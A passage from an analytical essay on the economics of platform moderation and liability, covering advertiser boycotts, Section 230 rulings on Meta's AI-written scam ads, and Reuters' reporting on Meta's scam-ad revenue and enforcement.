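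Whether more sensitive advertisers make a network stricter depends on the cost of moderation. The table below applies Madio and Quinn's formula to the parameter values from one of their graphs, where users mildly enjoy the unsafe posts.

| Advertiser's loss from unsafe posts (λ) | Share removed if moderation is cheap | Share removed if moderation is expensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
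| 0.30 | 27% | 10% |
| 0.45 | 39% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 67% | 10% |

When moderation is expensive, the network eventually stops trying to satisfy very sensitive advertisers and lowers its prices instead. Common ownership may help here, since an AI developer already has models that can read posts and examine images, and can presumably moderate more cheaply than a network without them.

Madio and Quinn also compare the network's choice with what would be best for society, counting the harm that unsafe posts do to users but not the pleasure they give. The network removes too much when users hardly care about the posts but advertisers would suffer badly from them. It tends to remove too little when users feel strongly about the posts, whether they love or hate them. Leniency attracts users who love them. Users who hate them would prefer a cleaner network, but it would also bring in more ads, which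 annoy users, so the network has less reason to remove the posts.

Competition between social networks can loosen moderation. Users who enjoy unsafe posts can move to a more lenient rival, so each network has a reason to relax its rules. Even if users mildly dislike the posts, a network may moderate leniently to keep the number of ads down. Competition leads to stricter moderation only if users dislike the posts strongly enough. Breaking up a company that owns several social networks might therefore loosen enforcement. This result is less relevant to a split between Grok and X, which would not create another social network.

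### Would the owner want better detection?

A company that can build a good filter may not want one. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models users who differ in how extreme their posts are. In the model, all users dislike reading posts more extreme than their own, and the most extreme users get the most out of posting. A network funded by advertising earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible, while one funded by subscriptions can also choose its fee.

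Suppose that filters never make mistakes and that posts range from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). In one of Liu and colleagues' graphs, the network funded by advertising removes everything above 0.71 and the one funded by subscriptions removes everything above 0.41, while the best cut-off for users as a whole is 0.61. But if users care enough about posting, a subscription network may not moderate at all, because the fee has already driven away the mild users and those who remain are harder to offend.

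Real filters make mistakes, and the network funded by advertising may prefer that. With the same numbers, a perfect filter leaves it with 71 percent of all potential users. A filter that catches 80 percent of banned posts and wrongly deletes 20 percent of permitted ones leaves it with 84 percent. Some mild users leave, but a larger number of extreme users stay because some of their posts get through. The network would therefore reject the perfect filter even if it were free. This changes if users strongly resent having their posts deleted, because mistakes then drive away too many mild users. A subscription network always prefers the more accurate filter, because it can raise its fee as the service improves.

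I would not put too much weight on the contrast.

This theory assumes a fixed advertising price. In Madio and Quinn's model, by contrast, advertisers will pay more to appear on a safe network, which would reward a better filter. Liu and colleagues also compared the published rules of 103 social media sites and found that those with advertising tended to be less restrictive, though they call this evidence preliminary. It is hard to judge from published rules how accurate a site's filters are.

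Under the theory, subscriptions give owners a reason to want accurate filters if users dislike content more extreme than their own. Most chatbots run on subscriptions, but somebody who subscribes to one because it will undress women in photographs will not pay more once a filter prevents it.

### What happened when advertisers left

In 2017 major brands learned that YouTube was running their ads alongside terrorism-related videos, and many stopped advertising there. *From brand safety to suitability* (Griffin, 2023) reports that YouTube then began to check automatically whether each video eligible for ads was safe for brands, and sorted videos into three tiers so that advertisers could choose how much risk to accept. When a moderator finds a video unsuitable for brands but the video breaks no rule, YouTube can remove the ads and leave the video up.

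Advertisers evidently can make a platform act. YouTube acted even though its advertising revenue was growing, from about $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018, according to figures that its owner, Alphabet, published later. But a video can do viewers just as much harm without ads, so much of the new effort protected brands rather than the audience. YouTube also overreached. Its policy denied ads to videos discussing war or tragedy, and an independent investigation found that words such as "gay" could make a video lose its ads when an otherwise identical video kept them. This looks like the case in which a network moderates too much because it responds mainly to advertisers.

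Many large advertisers boycotted Facebook in 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, to demand better rules against hate speech. Shortly afterwards, the major platforms agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with those of the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body. Griffin doubts that large companies will generally want the same things as the campaigners who encouraged the boycott.

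Twitter is a harder test, because the advertisers left and mostly stayed away. When Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and promised looser moderation, the world's largest buyer of advertising space classed it as a high-risk platform, and several luxury brands paused their ads or quit. Twitter sold $1.08 billion of advertising in the second quarter of 2022. In the same quarter of 2026, X sold $367 million, a fall of about two thirds, according to MediaPost's *SpaceX Q2 Earnings Show X's Shrunken Ad Biz* (2026). Advertising revenue had partly recovered in 2025, when it was about 7 percent higher than in 2024, but it was still 21 percent lower than in 2023 and 59 percent lower than in 2021, according to *Elon Musk’s Hard Sell to Advertisers Failed to Move the Needle* (2026). Moderation may not explain the whole decline, since Musk also insulted advertisers in public.

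Losing this much money did not make X return to its old policies. Musk hired Linda Yaccarino, a veteran of television advertising, to win marketers back, but X abandoned most of its brand-safety work, according to MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026), an opinion piece. In 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and some of its members for staying away. A court rejected the antitrust claim, as Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026) recounts. The federation still settled, according to MediaPost, by agreeing never again to organise an alliance for responsible media. Advertisers had already been punishing the company for three years when Grok's sexualised images spread on X around the turn of 2026.

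X's owner also has much less to fear from an advertiser boycott than Twitter did. Advertising made up around 90 percent of Twitter's revenue in 2022, according to Social Media Today. In the second quarter of 2026, it made up about a sixth of revenue at SpaceX's AI division and 5 percent at SpaceX as a whole, going by MediaPost's figures. A company with several businesses has more to lose if its reputation suffers, but it can also use the profitable ones to support a damaged one.

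### Harmful ads are a different problem

The theories of moderation above deal with harmful posts, and the boycotts were about ads appearing next to such posts. A network that removes a violent video loses some attention but may gain advertisers. In scam advertising, the ad itself does the harm and the person responsible for it is a paying customer, so the network loses a payment when it removes the ad.

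Honest advertisers have a reason to want scammers gone, because scammers' bids push up ad prices. But the platform collects those higher prices, so its interests conflict with those of honest advertisers. By contrast, both can gain when the platform removes a violent video.

A boycott over scam ads would also be harder to start. Anybody could take a screenshot of a well-known brand's ad beside a terrorist video, but an advertiser cannot easily find out that it has been bidding against fraudsters. The tools that Griffin describes let advertisers avoid certain videos and posts, but don't let them avoid certain competitors. Brands do notice when scammers impersonate them, and Meta gave those scams priority in enforcement.

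## The argument that legal liability matters more than ownership

Courts might punish a platform for carrying scams even if users and advertisers don't. Some economists and lawyers expect a company to police the harms it has to pay for, whether or not it also owns an AI model. Liability directly lowers the enforcement threshold. In the earlier example, the company earned 95 from each account and lost 100 on each fraudulent one, so the threshold was 95 percent. If courts made the company pay victims another 100 per fraudulent account, the threshold would fall to 95/200, or 47.5 percent, without any change in what the company owns.

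### Why a platform may prefer to keep harmful firms

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) analyses a platform that charges firms for each interaction with a user, such as one showing of an ad, and lets users join for free. Some firms are harmful and the rest are safe. Both kinds sometimes hurt users, but harmful firms do it more often and gain more from each interaction. Only harmful firms do damage that exceeds their gains. Firms know which kind they are, but the platform does not.

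The platform can keep harmful firms out by raising the price until they leave, or by auditing, which means spending money to detect and block them. Raising the price is cheaper, but it only works if safe firms are willing to pay more than harmful ones.

Suppose a harmful firm gains H from an interaction and hurts the user with probability h, while a safe firm gains S and hurts the user with probability s. Each time a user is hurt, the firm responsible pays damages F. A harmful firm will then pay the platform up to H − hF, and a safe one up to S − sF. The two amounts are equal when

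F = (H − S)/(h − s).

The platform can price out harmful firms if firms pay more than a certain amount in damages. Below that amount, harmful firms can outbid safe ones whatever price the platform sets.

If H = $40, S = $20, h = 0.5, s = 0.1 and each harm does $100 of damage, a harmful interaction does $50 of damage on average and a safe one does $10. The dividing line is F = $20/0.4 = $50. Ten percent of firms are harmful.

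If firms can pay for all the harm they do, F is $100. A harmful firm would then expect to gain $40 and pay $50, so it would stay away even if the platform charged nothing, and platform liability would be unnecessary.

If firms can pay only $52 of each harm, a harmful firm will pay the platform up to $14 and a safe one up to $14.80. The platform would earn $1,332 by charging $14.80 and keeping only the 90 safe firms, or $1,400 by charging $14 and keeping all 100, so it keeps the harmful firms even though it could easily get rid of them. Now suppose the platform has to pay the other $48 of each harm. It expects 14 harms if it keeps every firm and 9 if it keeps only the safe ones. Its profit is then $728 at the lower price and $900 at the higher one, so it raises the price and the harmful firms leave.

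Most online fraudsters are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay or that courts cannot reach them. F is then zero. Harmful firms will pay up to $40 and safe ones only $20, so any price that drove out the harmful firms would drive out the safe ones first. The platform charges $20. If it pays P for each harm, a harmful firm brings it $20 and costs it 0.5P, so it prefers to keep harmful firms as long as

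20 > 0.5P, or P < $40.

Making the platform pay $30 per harm would therefore compensate some victims without leading it to block a single harmful firm.

### How much should the platform pay?

Hua and Spier show that the best level of platform liability can be lower than the harm that firms leave unpaid. When harmful firms outbid safe ones, their formula for the best level is

P = D − F − (1 − s/h)(F* − F),

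where D is the harm and F* is the dividing line. With the numbers above, that is 100 − 0.8 × 50, or $60.

The table shows why. It extends the example by assuming that catching a share e of the harmful firms costs the platform 2e² dollars per firm on the platform.

| Platform pays per harm | Platform's profit on a harmful interaction | Harmful firms blocked | Net gain to society per 100 firms | Same, ignoring harmful firms' profits |
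| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $20 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $60 | −$10 | 25% | $12.50 | $62.50 |
| $80 | −$20 | 50% | $0 | $100 |
| $100 | −$30 | 75% | −$37.50 | $112.50 |

At $60, the platform loses $10 on each harmful interaction, which equals society's loss ($50 of harm minus the firm's $40 gain). At $100, it loses $30, so it will spend up to $30 to prevent a $10 loss to society. It audits too much because it ignores the $20 that a harmful firm keeps after paying for the ad.

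Hua and Spier count that $20 as a benefit because they weigh firms, users and the platform equally. This makes sense when the firm is a legal business with a risky product, but it is hard to defend when the firm is a swindler whose profit is the victim's money. The last column leaves out the $20, which makes full liability the best of the five levels. Their case for partial liability is therefore a poor argument for limiting liability for scam ads.

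They also assume that the platform cannot charge detected harmful firms a higher price, and note that liability would have to be higher if it could. A penalty bid is such a price. If the platform in the example could charge a detected harmful firm the whole $40, it would keep that firm until liability exceeded $80, twice the previous level.

The case for liability is weaker on a shopping site, where users agree to each purchase. Buyers who expect some products to be dangerous pay less for all of them, which reduces what the platform can charge sellers. If buyers can see how carefully the platform checks sellers and take account of all the harm, liability is unnecessary. Scam ads fall in between, since people don't choose which ads they see but do choose to send money. A woman whose photograph somebody has turned into a fake nude never agreed to anything, so the stronger case for liability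 applies to her.

In practice, few victims sue. Christopher Calise, the lead plaintiff in a class action against Meta, lost about $49 on a car-engine kit, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. If only one victim in ten collected damages, a court would have to award $600 for each $100 loss to give the platform the same incentive as paying every victim $60. Hua and Spier agree that expensive litigation can justify higher liability. Governments can also penalize platforms without waiting for victims to sue, as Taiwan does with fines over scam ads.

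### Does ownership stop mattering?

Hua and Spier's argument does not depend on who made the ad. They also apply it to newspapers, which supports the view that liability matters regardless of who owns the AI.

The earlier comparison of one owner with two also partly supports this view. Suppose that misuse revenue replaces 80 cents of every dollar that the companies lose by forgoing safety, and that liability reduces this to 30 cents. Total safety then rises from 0.25 to 0.35 if separate companies own the model and the platform, and from 0.20 to 0.70 if one company owns both. Both increases are larger than the 0.05 difference that a merger or break-up would have made at 80 cents, but liability raises safety far more under a single owner.

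In *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (2023), since published in the *International Economic Review*, the economist Yusuke Zennyo reaches a less favourable conclusion about liability for companies with several businesses. The paper studies a marketplace whose sellers decide how much to spend on safety. The platform would not accept liability voluntarily, because sellers would then spend less on it. A law imposing liability can help or hurt consumers. It is more likely to help when the platform faces competition, and less likely when the platform also sells its own goods or when the other sellers lack the assets to pay damages.

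The last result seems to contradict Hua and Spier, who find liability most useful against judgment-proof firms. The findings differ mainly because of what the sellers and the platform can do. In Zennyo's model, sellers can make their products safer, and holding the platform liable may weaken their reason to do so. A fraudster has no safer version of the product to offer, so that drawback doesn't arise. Zennyo also finds that liability does more good when the platform can screen out judgment-proof sellers, because the platform then invests more in screening. For scam ads, Hua and Spier's assumptions seem more realistic. The result about a platform's own goods still suggests that ownership can matter, although a company that sells chatbot subscriptions doesn't compete with scammers the way a shop competes with its outside sellers.

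### The case against broad immunity

American law mostly protects platforms from this kind of liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Courts have long applied it to ads. In 2009, for example, a federal court dismissed a suit against Google by people whom an advertiser had tricked into buying unwanted mobile-phone services.

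In *Foundations For Platform Liability* (2025), Spier and the legal scholar Rory Van Loo argue that economics does not support such broad protection. They write that judges and lawmakers assumed that platforms would police bad actors voluntarily because safety is good for business, and that liability would stifle innovation and limit people's access to online services. Congress made these assumptions when economists had barely begun to study platforms.

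They answer the first argument for immunity by pointing out that many victims are not the platform's users, that bad actors often cannot pay, and that platforms make money from engagement whether or not it is harmful. Automated monitoring has also made it cheaper to find abuse. They take the second argument, that liability could stifle innovation, more seriously, but deny that it justifies immunity, because lawmakers can instead lower the damages or hold platforms liable only when they are at fault.

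Spier and Van Loo describe harm that a platform causes by itself as "the easy economic case" for liability. A company whose own chatbot produces an abusive image, and whose own network spreads it, is closer to that case than a company that sells ad space to a scammer. Spier and Van Loo do not try to settle how to weigh free speech or fairness against efficiency. Because Spier is an author of both works, they are not independent support for the same conclusion.

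### Does Section 230 cover ads that the platform's AI wrote?

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that others provide. A company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information also counts as a provider. Platforms that offer AI tools to advertisers may therefore not be protected from liability for ads those tools help create.

In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on two suits over fake investment ads on Facebook and Instagram. In the first, *Bouck v. Meta*, investors had joined WhatsApp groups where scammers persuaded them to buy a Chinese company's shares, which ended up nearly worthless. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI ad-writing tool, and that Meta had therefore generated some of the false statements itself. Seeborg held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if this was true.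 Meta had argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers supplied everything illegal. Seeborg answered that although the tool needed the scammers' "inspiration", the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, two financial professionals sued because scammers used their likenesses in ads. They argued that Meta's algorithms amplified the ads, but did not claim that its AI had written them. Seeborg dismissed the case on the same day. He considered the targeting tools neutral because the scammers had chosen the false content and Meta had only helped to spread it.

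Under this reasoning, a platform's liability depends partly on whether it owns the AI that wrote the ad. A platform can lose its immunity if the ad was written with its own AI, but keeps it if the same ad was written with another company's chatbot. This gives platforms that offer ad-writing tools a reason to build safeguards into them. A platform could also restore its immunity by withdrawing its tool, but this would protect nobody because scammers could write their ads elsewhere.

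The investors still lost. In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements in connection with buying securities. To get around Section 230, the investors had to argue that Meta had helped to make the false statements, but that made their suit one about securities fraud, which belonged under federal law. In July, another judge dismissed two similar class actions for the same reason. The investors in those cases had lost nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, doubts that the *Bouck* investors could win a federal securities claim.

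The securities law would not help Meta against victims of fake medicines or fake shops, so Seeborg's March ruling on AI-written ads may matter more in other cases. But the ruling is one trial judge's view of what the investors alleged. He did not find that Meta's AI had written the ads, and other judges are free to disagree.

### Where the suits against Meta stand

| Who is suing | Main complaint | Latest known step |
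| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook users (*Calise*) | Meta broke its contract by tolerating scam ads | Judge let the case proceed, September 2025; Meta filed a further brief in its appeal, September 2026 |
| Investors (*Bouck* and two similar suits) | Meta helped to create fraudulent ads | Judges dismissed all three, June and July 2026 |
| Financial professionals (*Suddeth*) | Meta spread ads that used their likenesses | Judge dismissed the first version, March 2026; Meta sought another dismissal, August 2026 |
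| US Virgin Islands | Meta limited enforcement to protect revenue | Filed December 2025 |
| Consumer Federation of America | Meta misled consumers about safety | Meta asked the court to dismiss, June 2026; the group opposed this in July |
| Santa Clara County, California | Unfair competition and false advertising | Filed May 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Deceptive trade practices | Filed October 2026 |
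| Users who lost money to crypto scams | Meta helped to create, place and target the ads | Filed September 2026 |

*Calise* has gone on the longest. A trial judge dismissed it in 2022 under Section 230. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims but revived the contract claims, Courthouse News reported. The users point to Meta's terms of service, which mention taking "appropriate action" against harmful content. In September 2025, Judge Jeffrey White ruled that their allegations, if true, could show that Meta had broken a promise. He also refused to enforce Meta's disclaimer of responsibility for such ads.

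Meta is asking the Ninth Circuit to reverse that ruling, arguing that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Seeborg, who sits in the same district as White, agreed with Meta in *Bouck* that the terms made no binding promise. Even if the users win, the contract may not protect them for long, because a company can rewrite its terms to promise less.

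Governments and consumer groups object to Meta's own conduct and public statements, as well as to the ads. The US Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) alleges that Meta capped how much revenue its vetting team could cost the company and charged suspected fraudsters a premium. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) also objects to the premium because it means Meta earns more from riskier advertisers. Santa Clara County alleges that Meta's AI tools create and modify scam ads, and seeks penalties, restitution and a court order to change Meta's conduct.

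Rhode Island was the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. It is asking for a civil penalty per violation, refunds for people who lost money, Meta's profits from scam ads, and a court-appointed monitor, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. These remedies would change Meta's incentives much more than a $49 refund. Taking back the profits resembles the forfeiture case in the threshold model, and the penalties would add to the cost of each fraudulent account. The monitor would be an outsider who could see how Meta decides what to block.

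Section 230 may still be an obstacle for these plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit rejected the *Calise* users' claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which Santa Clara is also using, but the county sued in state court, where judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Meta has invoked Section 230 against the Consumer Federation too. In *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*, on the federation's website, Winters (2026) quotes Meta as also arguing that its users agreed to terms that make "no guarantees" of safety.

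Meta denies that it tolerates scams. A spokesperson told FOX 13 Seattle that the allegations "misrepresent the reality of our work" (*Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*). Meta said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the previous year, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. The 92 percent figure covers only the ads that Meta removed, so it does not measure how many scam ads Meta missed, how long scam ads ran or what they earned.

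None of the rulings so far settles who is right about Meta's conduct. When judges decide whether to dismiss a suit, they assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask whether the law would offer a remedy. Several of the suits also rely on the same internal documents, which Reuters described in 2025, so the growing number of plaintiffs adds little to the evidence.

### Would platforms block too much?

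A company that is liable for every scam it misses, but not for blocking honest advertisers, will protect honest advertisers only as far as they matter to its profits. At the 47.5 percent threshold, it would block accounts with a 48 percent chance of fraud. Of those accounts, 52 would belong to honest advertisers for every 48 that belonged to fraudsters.

Hua and Spier consider platforms that sometimes block safe firms by accident, and find that these mistakes call for the same liability or more. The platform loses the blocked firms' fees, so it audits less than it otherwise would, and higher liability makes up for this. However, they assume the platform charges safe firms everything they are willing to pay, so the platform's lost fee equals the safe firm's whole loss. Real ad auctions do not set prices this way. In Google's example, the advertiser with an Ad Rank of 80 paid only enough to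 beat the one at 50. A small shop that finds most of its customers on Facebook could lose far more from a mistaken ban than Meta would lose in fees.

Liability poses a greater danger to ordinary speech, because a platform earns almost nothing from a single post. Even a small risk of damages could make it delete lawful posts about a controversial subject. Limiting liability to paid ads would avoid much of this problem. The advertiser pays the platform, which usually reviews the ad before it runs, so the platform has the money and the opportunity to check it. However, a cautious platform might first refuse ads with political or medical messages.

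Goldman, a law professor who generally defends Section 230, objects that every self-service ad platform will always carry some scams. In *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, he warns that *Calise* could make Facebook liable for all of them. This is a good objection to strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, but it has less force against liability for fault. Even Consumer Reports (2025), which urged regulators to act against Meta, wrote that Meta "should not be strictly liable for all illegal activity" on its platforms. The group complained that Meta knew the scale of the problem and refused to take basic steps.

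Courts then have to decide what counts as fault. Meta argued in *Bouck* that it did not know what the ads contained, because software had reviewed them. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. He thought a jury could infer that Meta knew about ads as absurd as these. Goldman complains that Seeborg skipped the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something.

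The law could distort enforcement whether or not it treats automated review as knowledge. If automated review never counts, a company can avoid liability by keeping humans away from the ads. If every automated warning counts, the company may prefer software that gives fewer warnings. Hua and Spier mention a similar concern about the European Union, where platforms can escape liability for illegal content they are unaware of and so have a reason not to look for it. A legal duty to carry out specific checks, such as confirming who is paying for an ad, is harder to avoid this way because it applies even when the company suspects nothing.

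## What Meta's internal records show about scam advertising and enforcement

Most of what outsiders know about how Meta weighs scam revenue against enforcement comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained. Jeff Horwitz, sometimes with Engen Tham, described them in articles published between 6 November and 31 December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes reprint these articles as part of the pair's winning work. Employees in Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety departments wrote the documents over about four years.

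Outsiders have to rely on Reuters' quotations and summaries, so they cannot check how Meta's staff calculated most of the figures or whether other documents would put a decision in a better light. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". In the replies that Reuters printed, he disputed several interpretations but did not call any document fake. He may be right that the documents are selective, since people who leak documents about scams presumably choose the ones that worry them. But a selective leak is more likely to mislead readers about how typical a decision was than about whether Meta made it.

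### How much Meta earned

Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Besides fraud, this category includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. A narrower estimate covers only "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta showed users about 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, a little over 4 percent of its revenue. This is roughly an eighth of a cent each time an ad was shown.

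Reuters reports that Meta's staff use the term "violating revenue" for income from all ads that break its rules, but BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a law firm's announcement of the county's suit, applies the term to the $7 billion. Another Meta document mentions $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carry "higher legal risk". This also comes to $7 billion a year, so adding it to the total would probably count the same money twice.

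Stone called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, but he would not give it. Meta told Platformer only that fraud made up less than 10 percent of revenue, without saying how much less. However, Meta's managers used 10.1 percent as the starting point for their reduction targets, so they evidently considered it accurate enough for planning. If half of the ads in the estimate were legitimate, the rest would account for about $8 billion in revenue.

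Other advertisers would replace only some of this revenue if Meta blocked the ads. In its public filings to investors, Meta writes that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect may be material. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, but Meta was describing a loss of revenue that was already happening.

A British regulator also found that Meta's products played a part in 54 percent of payments-related scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. That figure doesn't separate paid ads from free posts and messages, so it is weak evidence about advertising revenue.

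### Banning some suspects and charging others more

Before each ad auction, Meta's software estimates how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster. A ban requires 95 percent certainty. From 2024, likely scammers below that threshold had to pay a penalty bid, which Meta's staff called a centrepiece of their work against scams.

A penalty bid can either keep a scam off the platform or make it more profitable for Meta. Suppose a suspect bids 80 cents for an ad slot, two honest advertisers bid 50 and 45 cents, and the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. Without a penalty, the suspect wins and pays about 50 cents. If Meta counts only three quarters of the suspect's bid, the 80 cents counts as 60 and still wins, but the suspect now pays about 67 cents, because that is the bid that counts as 50. Meta earns 17 cents more. If Meta counts only half of the suspect's bid, the honest advertiser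 who bid 50 cents wins and pays about 45, so Meta earns 5 cents less than it would without a penalty. Meta has not published its actual formula.

According to Reuters, Meta sold fewer scam ads as a result but earned more from those it did sell. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. If total revenue fell slightly, as Meta says, the policy was not a way to make money. It still cost Meta much less than banning the same advertisers would have.

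In 2024, Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 biggest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. The usual defence of such penalty bids, that Meta isn't sure an advertiser is running scams, is hard to apply when Meta had found this many violations. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but didn't say when. Reporters found that the address of Beijing Tengze's registered headquarters did not exist.

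Meta was similarly patient with other big spenders, allowing some to collect more than 500 strikes. In 2025 an employee began circulating a weekly report, which colleagues liked, on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most scam complaints from users. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still running more than six months later, one of which ran ads for unlicensed casinos. Meta took both down after Reuters asked about them.

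Revenue cannot explain all of Meta's leniency, because Meta also dealt badly with scams that nobody paid it to show. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these. Staff hoped to reduce that to 75 percent. In one case, hackers who had bought no ads from Meta took over the account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a crypto scheme. She and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports, by her estimate, but the account stayed online for over a month, and at least five of her military colleagues lost money. Meta may be spending too little on enforcement in general, which would also save it money but would not be meant to protect particular customers.

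### The limit on lost revenue

In February 2025 Meta told the team that vetted questionable advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, according to a document from that month. Meta's revenue was about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, so the limit for that period was about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and advised caution.

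Meta earned about $3.5 billion from higher-risk scam ads in the same length of time. If Meta lost all the revenue from every ad it blocked, the team could have removed less than 4 percent of those ads before reaching the limit.

Two other figures give some support to Meta's reply that this was a projection, not a hard limit. In early 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that together brought in $67 million a month. Two months of that revenue would have used up almost the whole allowance. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. On revenue of $90 billion, that cut is about $2.5 billion, or nearly 19 times the limit.

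These numbers may be compatible because other advertisers replaced most of the lost revenue, because the limit covered only some of Meta's measures, or because managers were willing to let the team exceed it. But even a soft limit could have made the team more timid if staff took their manager's warning seriously.

### Expected fines and actual revenue

Meta's staff were certain that the company would be fined over scam ads and expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads, which would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The same document states that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more strictly. Stone denied that this was company policy.

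Other documents partly support the account in the November document. The month before, executives had presented Mark Zuckerberg with a plan for what they called a moderate approach, under which Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon. A company with limited staff that wanted to prevent as much harm as possible would presumably start where people were losing the most money.

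Comparing fines with revenue overstates Meta's profit from scams, because Meta has costs and could sell some of the ad slots to other advertisers. But even if blocking all higher-risk scam ads lost Meta only a third of the $7 billion a year, it would lose $2.3 billion every year, compared with penalties of at most $1 billion. If Meta expected to be fined whatever it did, the fines gave it no reason to block another fraudster. In the threshold model, only penalties that grow with the number of fraudulent accounts raise the cost of keeping each one.

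In 2025, Meta gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of its regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. One analysis estimated that Meta could have to pay as much as $9.3 billion if European and British lawmakers made it cover what its users lose to scams.

The $1 billion estimate may also be too low. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did too little about scam ads. If it confirms that finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), so the maximum fine is more than $12 billion. Any fine could be smaller, but the maximum is well above what Meta earned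 in a year from higher-risk scam ads.

### The crackdown in China

The Chinese government blocks Meta's social networks but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its total. Meta calculated that 19 percent of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and that about a quarter of all such ads on its platforms came from China.

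Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which earn a commission of about 10 percent. These agencies pass accounts on to smaller agencies, which find the advertisers, so Meta often has little idea who its customers are. As described earlier, Meta also let flagged ads from the large agencies keep running until a person had checked them. Yinolink, one of Meta's official partners, promised clients on its website an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with other agents.

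In 2024 Meta set up a special team to deal with the problem. Comparing banned ads before and after the team was set up is the closest thing in the documents to an experiment. The last column multiplies each share by 2024 China revenue to give a rough idea of the sums.

| Time | Enforcement | Banned ads as share of China revenue | Yearly equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the crackdown | Ordinary | 19% | $3.5 billion |
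| End of 2024 | Special team | 9% | $1.7 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Team disbanded | 16% | $2.9 billion |

According to one document, the team was "asked to pause" in late 2024 as a result of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in tests.

The comparison is informative because the company, the country and the software were much the same throughout, and banned ads fell when Meta tried harder and rose when it stopped. Meta clearly could have kept the share lower, so a lack of technical ability does not explain the 19 percent, or most of the later 16 percent.

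It was not a controlled experiment, however, and the banned share can rise without any increase in banned ads if legitimate advertising falls. Shein and Temu, two big online retailers that Meta did not consider a source of fraud, were together spending about $17 million a day in mid-2024, about a third of Meta's China revenue. If both had stopped advertising and nothing else had changed, the banned share would have risen from 9 to about 14 percent, so even that would not explain the whole rise to 16 percent.

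Scammers may also have found ways around the new defences, so some of the increase might have come even with the team in place. Meta's staff expected such workarounds when they proposed closing some of the worst accounts in May 2025. They wrote that "it's likely the revenue will return" because the advertisers could move to other accounts.

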